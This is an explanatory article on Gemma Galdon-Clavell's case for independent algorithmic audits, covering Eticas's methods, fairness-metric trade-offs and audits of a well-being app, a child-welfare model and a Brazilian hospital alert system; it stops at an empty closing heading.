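# Gemma Galdon-Clavell's case for independent algorithmic audits

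## From privacy assessment to audit: the argument and its origins

An algorithmic audit is a structured, independent examination of a specific AI system's data, model or effects that ends in documented findings. Organisations use such systems to shortlist job applicants, flag patients for extra care or rank welfare cases, often without the people concerned knowing how. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, a public-policy researcher who founded the Barcelona firm Eticas, argues that independent audits should hold these systems to account. She offers the audit as a concrete alternative to statements of ethical principle, which commit an organisation to fairness without specifying how to measure it. Auditing has spread well beyond her firm. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l’IA*, describes it as the main tool of AI regulation everywhere, and worries that it could become the only one and lose its substance through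 use.

### From smart cities to impact assessment

Galdon-Clavell came to AI from the study of cities. Her interest in public spaces led to a doctorate in 2012 on surveillance, security and urban policy, according to Response-ability's notes to a 2021 podcast interview with her. She then founded Eticas, in the same year according to Global Biz Outlook. City governments were then buying sensors, cameras and data platforms under the label "smart city". Galdon-Clavell (2013) wrote in *(Not so) smart cities?* that the officials buying these systems were mostly ill-equipped to judge their value or side effects. Galdon Clavell (2023) still had such buyers in mind in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, and listed due diligence and comparison between vendors among the uses of an audit. She wrote the checklist for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators,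 but the views in it are hers and not the board's official position.

In between she worked on impact assessment. Galdon Clavell and Duboc (2016), in *Tailoring responsible data management solutions to specific data-intensive technologies*, looked at the methods then on offer, privacy impact assessment among them, and concluded that none turned society's concerns about security technology into technical specifications in a systematic way. Their own method, which they called societal impact assessment, has four parts:

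- Desirability: whether anyone needs the technology at all, judged by a clear definition of the problem and an analysis of costs and benefits.
- Acceptability: how citizens, and the staff who run the system, perceive it and consent to it.
- Ethics: the rights and values at stake, including the idea of "security" that the project serves.
- Data management: consent, individual control, anonymisation and the legal duties around them.

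The order matters because, on their account, engineers can choose a sensible way to anonymise data only after somebody has worked through the first three parts. Other European researchers were developing similar ideas. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the EU project SAPIENT found that smart surveillance was exposing the limits of the concept of "personal data", and called for assessments that cover society and fundamental rights as well as economics.

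### What a privacy assessment does, and what an audit adds

In a privacy impact assessment, an organisation reviews the risks its data processing would pose to the people the data describe, before the processing begins. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls its version a data protection impact assessment and requires one where the risk is likely to be high. The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, sets out the risks to people's rights and lists the measures it plans to take against those risks. The organisation that wants to run the system therefore writes the assessment itself, before the system has affected anybody.

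Audits have different origins from privacy assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* traces audits partly to financial auditing and partly to social-science experiments in which researchers send out identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. Galdon-Clavell's version draws on all three. The first steps in her checklist resemble a privacy assessment reviewed by someone other than the system's owner. The auditor asks for the data protection impact assessment or, if there isn't one, records the owner's justification for its absence. The auditor then looks for evidence on the system's purpose, on its necessity and proportionality, and on redress, meaning whether people can get an explanation of a decision and have someone review it.

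The auditor then adds statistical tests on the system's actual data, looking for gaps between groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age or ethnicity that is legally or socially suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. The auditor also tries to measure how decisions based on the model affect people. A public report describes the system, the method and the repairs, while a fuller internal report can stay private.

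She wanted the additions partly because she thought the existing duties had little force. In Renaissance Numérique's interview *Actors’ views* (2022), she pointed out that the GDPR already calls for automated systems to be justified and assessed, said that this was not happening, and complained that regulators continue "to trust words instead of planning for actions and facts". This is a practitioner's testimony, and she gave no count of missing assessments.

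### The REM!X audit

Privacy practice conflicted with the search for discrimination when Eticas audited a well-being app called REM!X. Alpha Health, a team at the telecoms company Telefónica, had built the app as a prototype for managing anxiety and stress. Users entered how they felt, how they wanted to feel and what they were doing, and the app suggested short exercises and challenges. It also used the phone's sensors. Eticas did most of the audit in 2019, working with Carlos Castillo of Pompeu Fabra University. *Ethics Audit* (Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

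The auditors began with data protection. They judged location to be the main way someone could re-identify a user, citing research that four location points are enough to single a person out. Gender seemed to matter little for the recommendations. They advised Alpha Health to drop location, gender and light sensor readings, and the company did so.

The auditors then turned to discrimination. They planned to sort users into groups, decide which groups needed protection, choose metrics and compare the groups. They could not define the groups, because the records no longer held anything to define them by. They asked for data from the prototyping stage, when the app had still recorded gender, and found that none of the training datasets contained protected attributes. Alpha Health's own user tests had involved fewer than eight participants. The auditors wrote that looking for bias had become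 "a very challenging endeavour", and attributed this in part to their own advice.

The auditors were left with indirect evidence. They interviewed staff, read through the recommendations and sorted 206 app-store comments by the commenter's name and picture, identifying 61 women and about 23 men. One recommendation, to paint your nails, came with a picture of a woman's hands, but the auditors could not tell whether women received it more often than men, a basic question in a bias audit. The recommendations also seem to have been less useful. One commenter complained of being told to tidy their room or do yoga while on public transport, which the auditors thought was probably due to the missing location data.

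Martín Zamorano and colleagues reported no direct evidence of bias and rated the risk as low. They decided against a trial with a representative sample of users because it would have meant collecting the sensitive data they had advised the company to give up. That seems reasonable for a free app that suggests going for a walk. But a finding of "no direct evidence" is worth very little when the data needed to detect bias do not exist. The report still compares this finding with Alpha Health's promise not to discriminate, as though it helped show that the company had kept that promise.

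The auditors also thought that removing the attributes had itself reduced the potential for discrimination, which now looks optimistic. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report that one recurring pattern in Eticas's later work is structural bias that persists in a model's outputs after developers have removed protected attributes from the training data. Bias can persist through a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for another. For example, a person's job history may reveal their sex.

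The auditors concluded that developers should collect protected attributes for the training sample and for early use, even if they do not mean to keep them, and should test for bias before release. Galdon-Clavell, Martín Zamorano and Castillo repeated the point in a 2020 conference paper with Oliver Smith of Alpha Health and Aleksandar Matic, *Auditing Algorithms: On Lessons Learned and the Risks of Data Minimization*. By 2023, something like a working compromise had emerged. An auditor using Galdon-Clavell's checklist looks for a separate, de-identified store of information needed for testing but not for training, and for a policy of keeping a sample of training data for audits.

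### The case for an independent examination

Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders set out the argument most fully in a 2024 workshop paper, *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*. They say most attempts to make AI accountable are either too general or too specific.

Impact assessments that stop at principles and commitments, with little technical input, are too general. They lack ways to measure whether a company keeps its commitments, as the audit of REM!X shows. Alpha Health already had an ethics strategy when Eticas arrived, with promises such as collecting the minimum amount of data and continually assessing the app's effect on the community. For each promise, the auditors had to propose a way to measure whether the company was keeping it. Without such measures, a company can sincerely believe in non-discrimination and still be unable to detect, or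 show anyone else, that it has failed.

The too-specific ones are software toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas, which compute differences between groups from a dataset of a model's decisions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that these measure the model's outputs and miss what happens to people. Their example uses the impact ratio, the measure behind New York City's law on automated hiring tools. It is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's, and a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning level. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates. Both rates are 0.5, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0 even though the employer has hired 50 men and only one woman.

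The ratio leaves out information such as why so few women applied. The same paper describes a hypothetical company with such a bad reputation for not hiring women that only very strong female candidates apply. Its managers know about the reputation and keep acceptance rates equal for men and women. A model trained on those records learns to apply a higher standard to women, yet its decisions show no gap. Comparing the applicants with the population would point to a possible problem.

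It would only be a flag, because women might be scarce among the applicants for reasons unrelated to the employer. The ratio also means little with only two female candidates, since changing one decision would make it 0 or 2. But the example does show that a system can get a passing score and still have a serious problem. In Europe, a person often makes the final decision after the model has run, so an auditor who sees only the model's outputs may be checking decisions that nobody took.

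Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore conclude that an audit has to cover the data, the model and the effects together, and they compare this with drug testing. Before approval, a drug that works in the laboratory must still go through clinical trials, where researchers look for benefits and side effects in people, and many drugs fail at that stage. The trials run in phases so that fewer people bear the early risk. The comparison is a good argument for testing outside the laboratory, but an audit falls short of a clinical trial in two respects. A controlled trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who do not, whereas an Eticas audit mainly compares groups with each other and with population statistics, which can reveal an unequal outcome but not whether people would have fared better without the system. Auditors also lack a medicines regulator's power to keep a product off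 the market.

Galdon-Clavell thinks the examiner must be independent because she distrusts assurances that nobody checks. The reasons given so far don't require independence, since a company could in principle test its own data, model and effects.

### Types of audit and the stages they cover

Galdon Clavell and Magaard reserve the word "audit" for an independent examination of a specific system that is in use or close to it. This excludes journalism, advocacy and rankings of how ready countries are for AI. It also excludes certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because the certifier examines an organisation's procedures and paperwork rather than how any system behaves. They also think an audit achieves accountability only if it is published.

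The two main types of audit are second-party and third-party, with the system's owner counted as the first party. In a second-party audit, the owner, buyer or funder engages an outside auditor, who gets access to internal material; REM!X is an example. A third-party audit, also called adversarial, is done by outsiders who have no contract with the owner and usually no access to internal material. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) presents it as a way for researchers, journalists and affected communities to examine a system when access is restricted. They can collect what a website displays, interview users, pool data that users donate, or create fake profiles and watch how the system treats them. Galdon Clavell also recommends a follow-up adversarial audit for high-risk systems, partly to check that the owner told the second-party auditor the truth.

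Eticas divides the life of a system into three stages. Pre-processing covers the data and the training of the model, in-processing covers the model in operation, and post-processing covers the decisions and effects that follow. (The REM!X report used the same terms for ways of correcting a biased algorithm.) An end-to-end socio-technical audit, as Eticas uses the term, covers all three stages and compares the system with the society it is used in. Galdon Clavell puts most of the effort into the data and the effects because, she argues, a model can perform very well by its own measures and still do harm in use.

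### Whether an audit can question the system itself

In the checklist, Galdon-Clavell herself concedes the most awkward objection to audits, that they start from an existing system and so do not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) press the point harder in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, arguing that if the auditor arrives after an institution has chosen the objective, the audit may certify an unequal policy and lend it technical authority. They call this risk "bias laundering".

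Their main example is an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It used predicted future costs as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Predicting something closer to need would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

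She has a reply in the same checklist. A system cannot pass unless its owner has dealt with proportionality. Under the GDPR's heading of necessity and proportionality, the auditor looks for evidence that the owner compared the AI component with other options, including better-tested ones that pose less risk to people's rights. If the system replaces an older way of working, the owner must have documented the reasons for the change. These requirements overlap a good deal with the first thing Ragnedda and Ruiu want an audit to establish, namely who set the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they chose AI.

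The health care case arguably supports her argument too. Researchers exposed the algorithm's bad objective by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were, which is the kind of evidence about effects that she wants auditors to collect. With the right data, an audit can detect a proxy that doesn't measure what it is meant to.

Some objectives are illegitimate even if a system treats every group identically. Ragnedda and Ruiu mention punitive welfare policies and surveillance that nobody should have automated. The checklist is weak at catching such objectives. Its questions mostly concern whether the owner made and documented an assessment, and it sets no standard for rejecting a poor one. Affected people may be consulted about their concerns, but they get no say over the objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu want them to have that say before deployment.

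The REM!X report suggests how this works in practice. Martín Zamorano and colleagues kept "desirability" from the 2016 method and wrote that somebody should have assessed the need for the app. They noted Alpha Health's rationale, that many people have unmet health needs, but did no cost-benefit analysis. The app was already built. An auditor who comes in at that stage can ask what case the owner made for building the system, and can say publicly if there was none, but someone else must have the power to stop it.

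## How an Eticas audit works, and how it was tested on census data

The fullest public account of the procedure is the checklist that Galdon Clavell wrote for the EDPB. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing* project page, the board launched the project at the initiative of Spain's data protection authority, partly to help regulators inspect AI systems. She submitted the checklist in January 2023, and the EDPB published it in June 2024. The checklist is meant for systems that make decisions about people from known data sources, such as rankings, risk scores and face recognition.

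### The paperwork

The audit starts with a model card, a form on which the auditor records basic facts about the system. The card lists the owner and suppliers, the purpose, the sources of the training data, the variables behind each decision and the objective function (the quantity the developers built the model to optimise). It also has fields for protected groups, selection rates by group and the ways people can challenge a decision. The auditor asks for the data protection impact assessment and other documents that ought to exist, such as data-sharing agreements and ethics approvals. Any gaps suggest where the auditor should look more closely.

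The auditor then draws a system map, which the developers complete and validate. The map separates the model from the system and the process around it. In a ride-hailing service, the model might predict demand, while the system is the whole app, including its interface and data pipelines. The process covers everything from when a piece of work comes in to how somebody uses the resulting decision. The auditor also asks who is responsible for each stage, whether every version of the model is traceable, and whether the owner has defined situations in which nobody should use the model.

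### Eight moments where bias can enter

Most of the remaining work is a search for bias. Galdon Clavell divides the path from the world to a decision, and back to the world, into eight steps she calls "moments of bias". The checklist mostly just names them, but Eticas defines them plainly in an annex it created for the campaign group Avaaz's 2023 submission to the United Nations. The examples below come from that annex.

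| Moment | Stage | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World to data | Pre-processing | Accurate records of an unequal past lead the model to repeat it |
| Data to population | Pre-processing | The records leave out some groups, so patterns do not carry over to them |
| Population to sample | Pre-processing | The people who use the system differ from those the designers had in mind |
| Sample to variables and values | Pre-processing | A variable oversimplifies the problem or acts as a proxy |
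| Variables and values to patterns | In-processing | The model fits old data so closely that it predicts new cases badly |
| Patterns to predictions | In-processing | A pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within groups |
| Predictions to decisions | Post-processing | The design of a chart or screen steers staff towards one option |
| Decisions to world | Post-processing | Staff accept the system's suggestion and ignore evidence against it |

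The checklist counts training as pre-processing but puts overfitting, which happens during training, under in-processing. It is more useful as a set of prompts than as a strict division into stages. It includes "privacy bias", the problem Eticas ran into with REM!X, and the annex suggests that the auditor could hold the protected attributes needed for testing. Oddly, the annex also lists removing sensitive attributes among the remedies for historical bias. The annex's notes describe the method as a prototype, designed mainly for recommender systems trained on labelled examples.

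### Testing and reporting

Galdon Clavell accepts that a regulator's inspector may not have time for all eight moments. The minimum is to define the protected groups, compare the system's output with a benchmark or known correct answers, check whether the training data represent the population, and calculate fairness metrics.

She suggests starting with two simple measures. If p1 is the share of a protected group that gets the favourable outcome and p2 is the share of the reference group, the risk difference is p1 − p2 and the risk ratio is p1/p2. For selection decisions, the risk ratio is the impact ratio described in the previous section. Rates of 24 and 30 percent give a difference of −6 percentage points and a ratio of 0.80. Rates of 1 and 3 percent give a difference of −2 points but a ratio of 0.33. The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, and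 when an outcome is rare, the ratio usually makes the disparity look worse.

The checklist sets no pass mark for either. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, traces the common 0.80 level to 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. She treats it as a benchmark rather than a legal finding and reports it alongside significance tests and group sizes. She also notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number.

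The next step, an adversarial audit, is optional. Galdon Clavell recommends it for high-risk systems and for unsupervised ones, which form their own categories without labelled examples. Unsupervised systems can pick up new variables from their data without anyone deciding that they should, and the resulting harm may be visible only in outcomes collected at scale.

The audit ends with an internal report and a public one, and the public one must propose when and how to repeat the audit. Periodic follow-up reports then provide evidence that the developers have kept testing. Galdon Clavell points out that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial auditors, propose solutions, monitor them and report on the results. This helps the client, but it means an auditor may end up assessing its own advice.

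### From probes to a diagnosis

The checklist leaves the auditor to decide how to combine the numbers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues proposed a more systematic way in their 2024 workshop paper. Their method uses three datasets:

- Training data: the variables the model uses, people's protected attributes, the correct answer for each person (the label) and the model's prediction.
- Operational data: the variables and predictions recorded while the system is in use.
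- Reference data: official statistics on how the protected groups are distributed in the population.

The auditor uses these to compute statistics, which the paper calls probes, and groups them into ten signals. Three signals concern mismatches between pairs of datasets. Another three concern the training data: whether other variables can act as proxies for protected attributes, whether the labels differ between groups, and whether the protected attributes help to predict the label. The last four concern the model and cover poor accuracy, unequal predictions, unequal errors, and predictions that mean different things for different groups. Existing toolkits mostly cover these last four.

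Each signal can have many causes, so the auditor interprets them together. Suppose recruiters were influenced by smart clothes, more when judging women than men, and nobody recorded what candidates wore. A model trained on their decisions would probably show proxies, unequal labels, unequal predictions and unequal errors, and the auditor would diagnose an omitted variable.

The same paper's example of an employer with a bad reputation among women produces a different combination. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 men apply, ten at each score from 1 to 10 on an aptitude test. Only ten women apply; four score 8, three score 9 and three score 10. The managers, who are watching their acceptance rates, hire the 30 men who scored 8 or more and the three women who scored 10. Both rates are 30 percent, so the impact ratio is 1.0 and the risk difference is zero. But the employer has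 rejected seven women who scored 8 or 9 and hired all 20 men with those scores.

A model that can infer sex from the rest of an application will learn the two cut-offs. Its predictions match the past decisions exactly, so it also passes tests of its errors. The Eticas method flags that women are 9 percent of the applicants but about half of the population, and that the data contain proxies for sex. Together, these signals suggest that the applicants were not a normal cross-section of the population and that the model can apply a different rule to women.

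The example is a fair criticism of tools that only compare overall rates, but a weaker criticism of fairness testing in general. Galdon Clavell and colleagues themselves describe "conditional" criteria, which compare people who are alike in relevant respects. Comparing men and women with equal scores would expose this employer. Reference data matter more when the records contain no trustworthy measure of merit, which is probably common.

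As the paper defines the method, one of the ten signals compares the operational data with the reference data. But the two have no columns in common, because the operational data contain no protected attributes and the reference data contain only protected attributes. To make the comparison, an auditor would first have to obtain or estimate the missing attributes.

### The comparison on census data

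Galdon Clavell and colleagues tested the method on the Adult Census Income dataset, a standard test set from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They simplified race to white and non-white, and sex to female and other. They then trained decision trees by ten-fold cross-validation, in which the predictions for each tenth of the data come from a model trained on the other nine tenths. They split the resulting dataset in two and treated one part as training data and the other as operational data.

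They compared their approach with AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and the impact ratio that New York City's hiring law requires. The table gives the main results on the training part, with the verdicts as published.

| Measure | Tool | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | Aequitas | 0.35, failed | 0.64, failed |
| Ratio of selection rates, inverted | AI Fairness 360 | 2.85, bias | 1.56, bias |
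| Impact ratio | New York method | 0.351, bias | 0.369, bias |
| Difference in selection rates | AI Fairness 360 | −0.158, bias | −0.072, no bias |
| False positive rate, ratio | Aequitas | 0.33, failed | 0.70, failed |
| False negative rate, ratio | Aequitas | 1.12, passed | 1.03, passed |
| False discovery rate, ratio | Aequitas | 1.2, passed | 1.25, passed |
| False omission rate, ratio | Aequitas | 0.33, passed | 0.56, passed |
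| Equal opportunity difference | AI Fairness 360 | −0.052, no bias | −0.012, no bias |
| Average odds difference | AI Fairness 360 | 0.058, no bias | 0.017, no bias |

"Selection" here means that the model predicts a high income. The first four rows show that it selected roughly 24 percent of men and 9 percent of women, a ratio of about 0.35. All three existing approaches flagged this disparity.

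The other six rows measure errors. A false positive is a low earner whom the model classifies as a high earner, and a false negative is the reverse. The false discovery and false omission rates count the same errors as shares of the model's positive and negative predictions. Equal opportunity compares the share of actual high earners that the model correctly identifies in each group, which was about five points lower for women. The average odds difference averages that gap and the gap in false positive rates.

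Several of the error tests passed, so a developer could report either a pass or a fail for the same model. For race, a developer could do this with the selection rates alone, because rates of about 20 and 13 percent fail when compared as a ratio but pass when compared as a difference.

The Eticas method added three findings:

- White people and men were over-represented in the training data. The published Aequitas figures allow a rough check for sex, since they imply about one woman for every two men.
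- The labels were unequal before any model saw them. Men were 19 percentage points more likely than women to be high earners, a larger gap than the 15.8 points in the predictions.
- Sex itself added little to the predictions even though it correlated with income, which suggests that other variables carried the same information. Deleting the sex column would therefore not have removed the disparity.

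Galdon Clavell and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can justify the disparities, the training data should be disqualified.

### Why some test has to fail

The verdicts are mixed partly because a model that makes no errors can still fail the impact ratio test when one group qualifies much less often than the other. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for something, and 30 of the men and 11 of the women qualify, the same 19-point gap as in the Adult labels. A perfect model selects exactly those people, so its impact ratio is 11/30, or 0.37, which fails the test.

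Choosing 30 people from each group would make the selection rates equal. But even if the model finds all 11 qualified women, the other 19 must come from the 89 who do not qualify. The false positive rate is then 21 percent for women and can be zero for men, so the model fails an error test. Choosing 11 from each group also makes the selection rates equal, but it means turning away 19 of the 30 qualified men, so the model fails a different error test.

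A lottery could equalise the selection rates and both error rates, because it ignores qualifications. But 30 percent of the men it selected would be qualified, compared with only 11 percent of the women, so the false omission and false discovery rates would still differ. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make the general point that "every model will be deemed unfair". Tolerances allow small differences in the metrics, but no useful model can pass every test when men's and women's qualification rates are this far apart.

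Their method does not remove the conflict, since its model signals measure much the same things. Somebody still has to decide which disparity matters most for a given use. But the extra signals can give reason to doubt the premise. If "qualified" means that past managers approved of a person, some of the 89 women may have been qualified all along, and bias would partly explain the difference in base rates. Error tests cannot reveal this because they rely on the labels being correct.

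### How far the comparison goes

The case study supports the claim that the toolkits' demos leave out useful information. It does not support the more serious charge, that a toolkit can approve an unfair system, because every approach flagged the gap between men and women. That charge rests on the example of the hypothetical employer.

The rival tools were also at a disadvantage. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledged that AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas are flexible toolboxes without a fixed audit workflow, and ran them as their public demos do. A skilled analyst could do more with either; DSSG, the group behind Aequitas, offers methods for correcting biased models as well as measuring bias. The paper therefore compares two demonstrations with an audit by specialists. Yet it describes the Eticas findings mostly in words and gives neither a table of probe values nor the thresholds at which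 a signal counts as raised, so readers cannot check them as they can check the other tools' results.

The reference data are a poor match for the dataset, whose respondents answered a census in 1994. The paper dates the reference data to 2020 in one place and 2022 in another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues said the mismatch does not disqualify their results. That is reasonable for sex, because the population share has barely changed, but weaker for race. The United States has become less white since 1994, which may explain part of the apparent over-representation. People in work would also be a better comparison for a model of earnings than the whole population.

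Two entries in the tables look wrong. The New York race ratio of 0.369 should match the Aequitas figure of 0.64, since both divide the same selection rates, and AI Fairness 360's 1.56 is the reciprocal of 0.64. The New York ratio on the operational data is 0.614, so 0.369 is probably an error. The paper also marks Aequitas's false omission ratio for sex as a pass at 0.33 but the false positive ratio as a fail at the same value, and gives no reason. Neither problem changes the main result for sex.

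The test's largest limitation is that it could not measure effects on people, which are the reason for this kind of audit. Nobody in the Adult data applied for anything or received a decision. The "operational" half came from the same census as the training half, so it could not show how a system changes in use. Population statistics can show who is missing from a dataset, but they are only a proxy for effects on people.

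Eticas has since released an open-source Python library that comes closer. Besides training and production data, it takes a third dataset of final decisions, including any changes made by staff. In its documentation's example, the disadvantaged sex makes up 60 percent of the training records, 30 percent of the production records and 15 percent of the final decisions. The data is only illustrative, and the example's model is right about half the time, but the example shows how a group's share can shrink in ways that a test of the model alone would miss.

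### Beyond bias

The method described so far mostly covers bias. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) extends the firm's approach to other risks, and its current version has ten categories and 70 subcategories. The categories are bias, privacy, reliability, governance, security and misuse, environmental impact, transparency, AI agents, human autonomy and organisational readiness. Galdón-Clavell lists twelve categories in her 2026 audit, apparently taken from a different version, which include resilience and manipulation but not agents.

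An Eticas audit aims to turn a named risk into a grade. The auditor picks a risk, lists the ways it can occur, runs a test for each, and places the measured value in a severity band. In the worked example, the risk is that GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023, leaks personal information. On a public benchmark, the model disclosed the information in 0, 51 and 84 percent of cases as the prompts became more adversarial, and Eticas graded it E.

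So far Eticas has run the whole process on benchmark data in two areas, privacy and bias. It has published 32 of the 70 subcategories but keeps the severity thresholds private, apart from those in worked examples. Other auditors can therefore adopt its vocabulary but can't reproduce most of its grades. The paper discloses that Eticas sells audits and owns the unpublished material.

One of the newer additions to Eticas's taxonomy is "measurement validity", or whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure. The American health algorithm failed on this point because it used cost as a proxy for medical need. Eticas does not yet have a working test for measurement validity.

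## What audits with access to internal records found

Auditors can sometimes catch a validity problem without a formal test, by finding out how the developers chose what to predict. Eticas did this in 2019 and 2020, when it audited a national child-welfare system in Latin America. The institution that funded the system prompted the audit, and the auditors got broad access to the data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings in July 2026 without naming the country, and readers can't check the auditors' summary against the report.

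### A child-welfare model that predicted separations

The system covers 3.9 million children. Its model uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month the system sends local childhood offices in pilot municipalities lists of children to prioritise, with suggested alerts for the 5 percent with the highest scores.

The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family, although officials described the score as a child's risk of vulnerability. This outcome was one of five candidate proxies, and the auditors found that the developers chose it because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm.

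Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a programme. The programmes may be full, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of the case. A model trained on separations therefore gives higher scores to children who resemble the agency's past cases. The American health algorithm had a similar flaw, but researchers could compare its scores with how ill the patients were. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report no independent measure of harm to children, so nobody knows how far the scores differ from the actual harm.

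### AUC, detection rate and precision

The reported performance figure was an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases a model flags against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, at every possible alert threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen child who was later separated a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

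A childhood office uses only one threshold, and two other measures describe what happens there. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged children who are real cases. The detection rate was 73 percent, so the model missed about one in four of the children who were separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not give the precision, but their other figures allow a rough illustration:

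- Of 100,000 children, about 300 are separated, since the rate is roughly 3 per 1,000.
- The system flags 5 percent, or 5,000 children.
- The flagged group includes 73 percent of the 300, or 219 children.
- Precision is 219/5,000, or 4.4 percent.

Only about 4 in 100 alerts are correct. Even a perfect model would be correct in only 6 of 100, because the system flags 5,000 children and there are only 300 cases. A flagged child is still about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child. That might justify offering the family a visit, but it would be a terrible basis for removing a child.

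Galdon Clavell and Magaard mistakenly write that the rarity of separations inflated the AUC. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated models of fixed skill on data where real cases made up 1, 10 or 50 percent of the total. The typical AUC was the same at all three rates. Rarity does lower precision. If one child in ten were separated, and the model flagged the same shares of cases and non-cases as above, its precision would be about 63 percent and its AUC would still be 0.94.

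The auditors' practical advice still mostly holds after this correction. A high AUC does not show how many cases the model misses at the threshold in use, and a caseworker could easily misread 0.94 as "94 percent accurate". Accuracy would also be a poor guide, since a model that flagged nobody would be 99.7 percent accurate. The auditors wanted to focus communication with caseworkers on the detection rate. But a system can detect 100 percent of cases by flagging every child, so caseworkers also need to know the precision.

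### Which children the model flagged

The auditors compared groups using Aequitas, one of the toolkits that Galdon Clavell and colleagues later criticised as too narrow. The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, yet non-indigenous children received high-risk predictions at 0.78 times the rate of indigenous children. Leaving out the attribute had not removed the disparity and had made it harder to monitor.

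Family history mattered even more. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. This may reflect real risk, but it can also create a loop in which one contact with the agency leads to more. The model had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and the auditors concluded that the model was in practice a poverty detector.

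These comparisons are hard to interpret because they cover predictions, not errors. If poorer children really are separated more often, an accurate model of separations will flag them more often. It is also unclear whether a flag helps or harms a child. Galdon Clavell and Magaard treat both the higher rate for indigenous children and the lower rate for foreign children as problems. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, and many migrants lack the national identification number that would put them in the records. Both concerns can be right if alerts bring unwanted scrutiny to some families and useful support to others. To find out, an auditor would need to know what the offices did after each alert.

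The system's clearest defect is that it scored children aged 16 and 17, and children without parental information, even though the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing. The AUC and the detection rate therefore don't measure how well it works for these children.

The auditors recommended telling every user what the model really predicts, testing whether it works equally well across territories, and using explicit rules for rare but serious signals such as a mother's substance abuse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether the government adopted any of these recommendations.

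### Robot Laura and the young women

Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a hospital alert system in Brazil, is easier to check because the funder published it in full. Laura estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital, using 24 hours of vital signs and details such as age, sex and length of stay. A screen shows staff the patients at highest risk. The developer took part voluntarily and supplied 2,874 records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. The auditors excluded the records of seven minors and reported the results in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021).

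Laura predicted death for 31.2 percent of men and 26.2 percent of women, but only 17.4 percent of men and 12.3 percent of women died. The 2021 report suggests that this overprediction may come from calibrating the system to avoid missed cases, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard now call it deliberate. That is plausible because Laura raised an alert at a score of only 0.069, and the company sets the threshold with each hospital's medical staff. At that threshold, the system flagged 398 of the 421 adults who died, and about half of its alerts were correct. Precision was much higher than in the child-welfare example, largely because deaths were much more common than separations.

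The auditors' main concern was women aged 18 to 39. They recommended warning hospital staff that Laura underestimates the risk for this group. The published counts allow a closer look:

| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 217 | 143 |
| Deaths | 12 (5.5%) | 20 (14.0%) |
| Alerts | 28 | 28 |
| Precision | 11 of 28 (39%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Missed deaths | 1 of 12 (8.3%) | 1 of 20 (5.0%) |
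| False alarms among survivors | 17 of 205 (8.3%) | 9 of 123 (7.3%) |

Laura's precision is much lower for women than for men, which means that a larger share of its alerts about women are false alarms. This is closer to overestimating women's risk than underestimating it. Most of the gap comes from the difference in death rates. If Laura had detected deaths and raised false alarms at the same rates for these women as for the men, its precision for them would have been about 43 percent, close to the actual 39 percent.

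The evidence of underestimation is the rate of missed deaths, which for these young women depends on a single patient. If Laura had flagged her, the women's rate would have been zero, lower than the men's. Among patients aged 40 to 59, Laura missed 4 of 52 deaths among women and 2 of 60 among men. This also suggests underestimation for women, but the difference could easily be chance. Checking more records from other hospitals would be sensible, but these numbers don't justify telling staff that the system underestimates the risk for young women.

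A deeper problem with judging Laura's alerts by deaths is that the hospital was already using the system. If an alert brought a nurse to the bedside in time and the patient lived, that alert counts as a false alarm in the data. The audit therefore cannot separate mistaken alerts from successful ones or show whether Laura saves lives. Showing whether it does would require a comparison with similar wards or periods without the system.

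The audit also found that Laura used the bed number to identify patients on screen, which made it easier to re-identify them, and that the company was not telling all hospital staff how accuracy varied between groups. In a later blog post, the Inter-American Development Bank wrote that Laura's team had learned about possible improvements from the results, but it did not report which ones the team made.

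### Barcelona Activa's hiring pipeline

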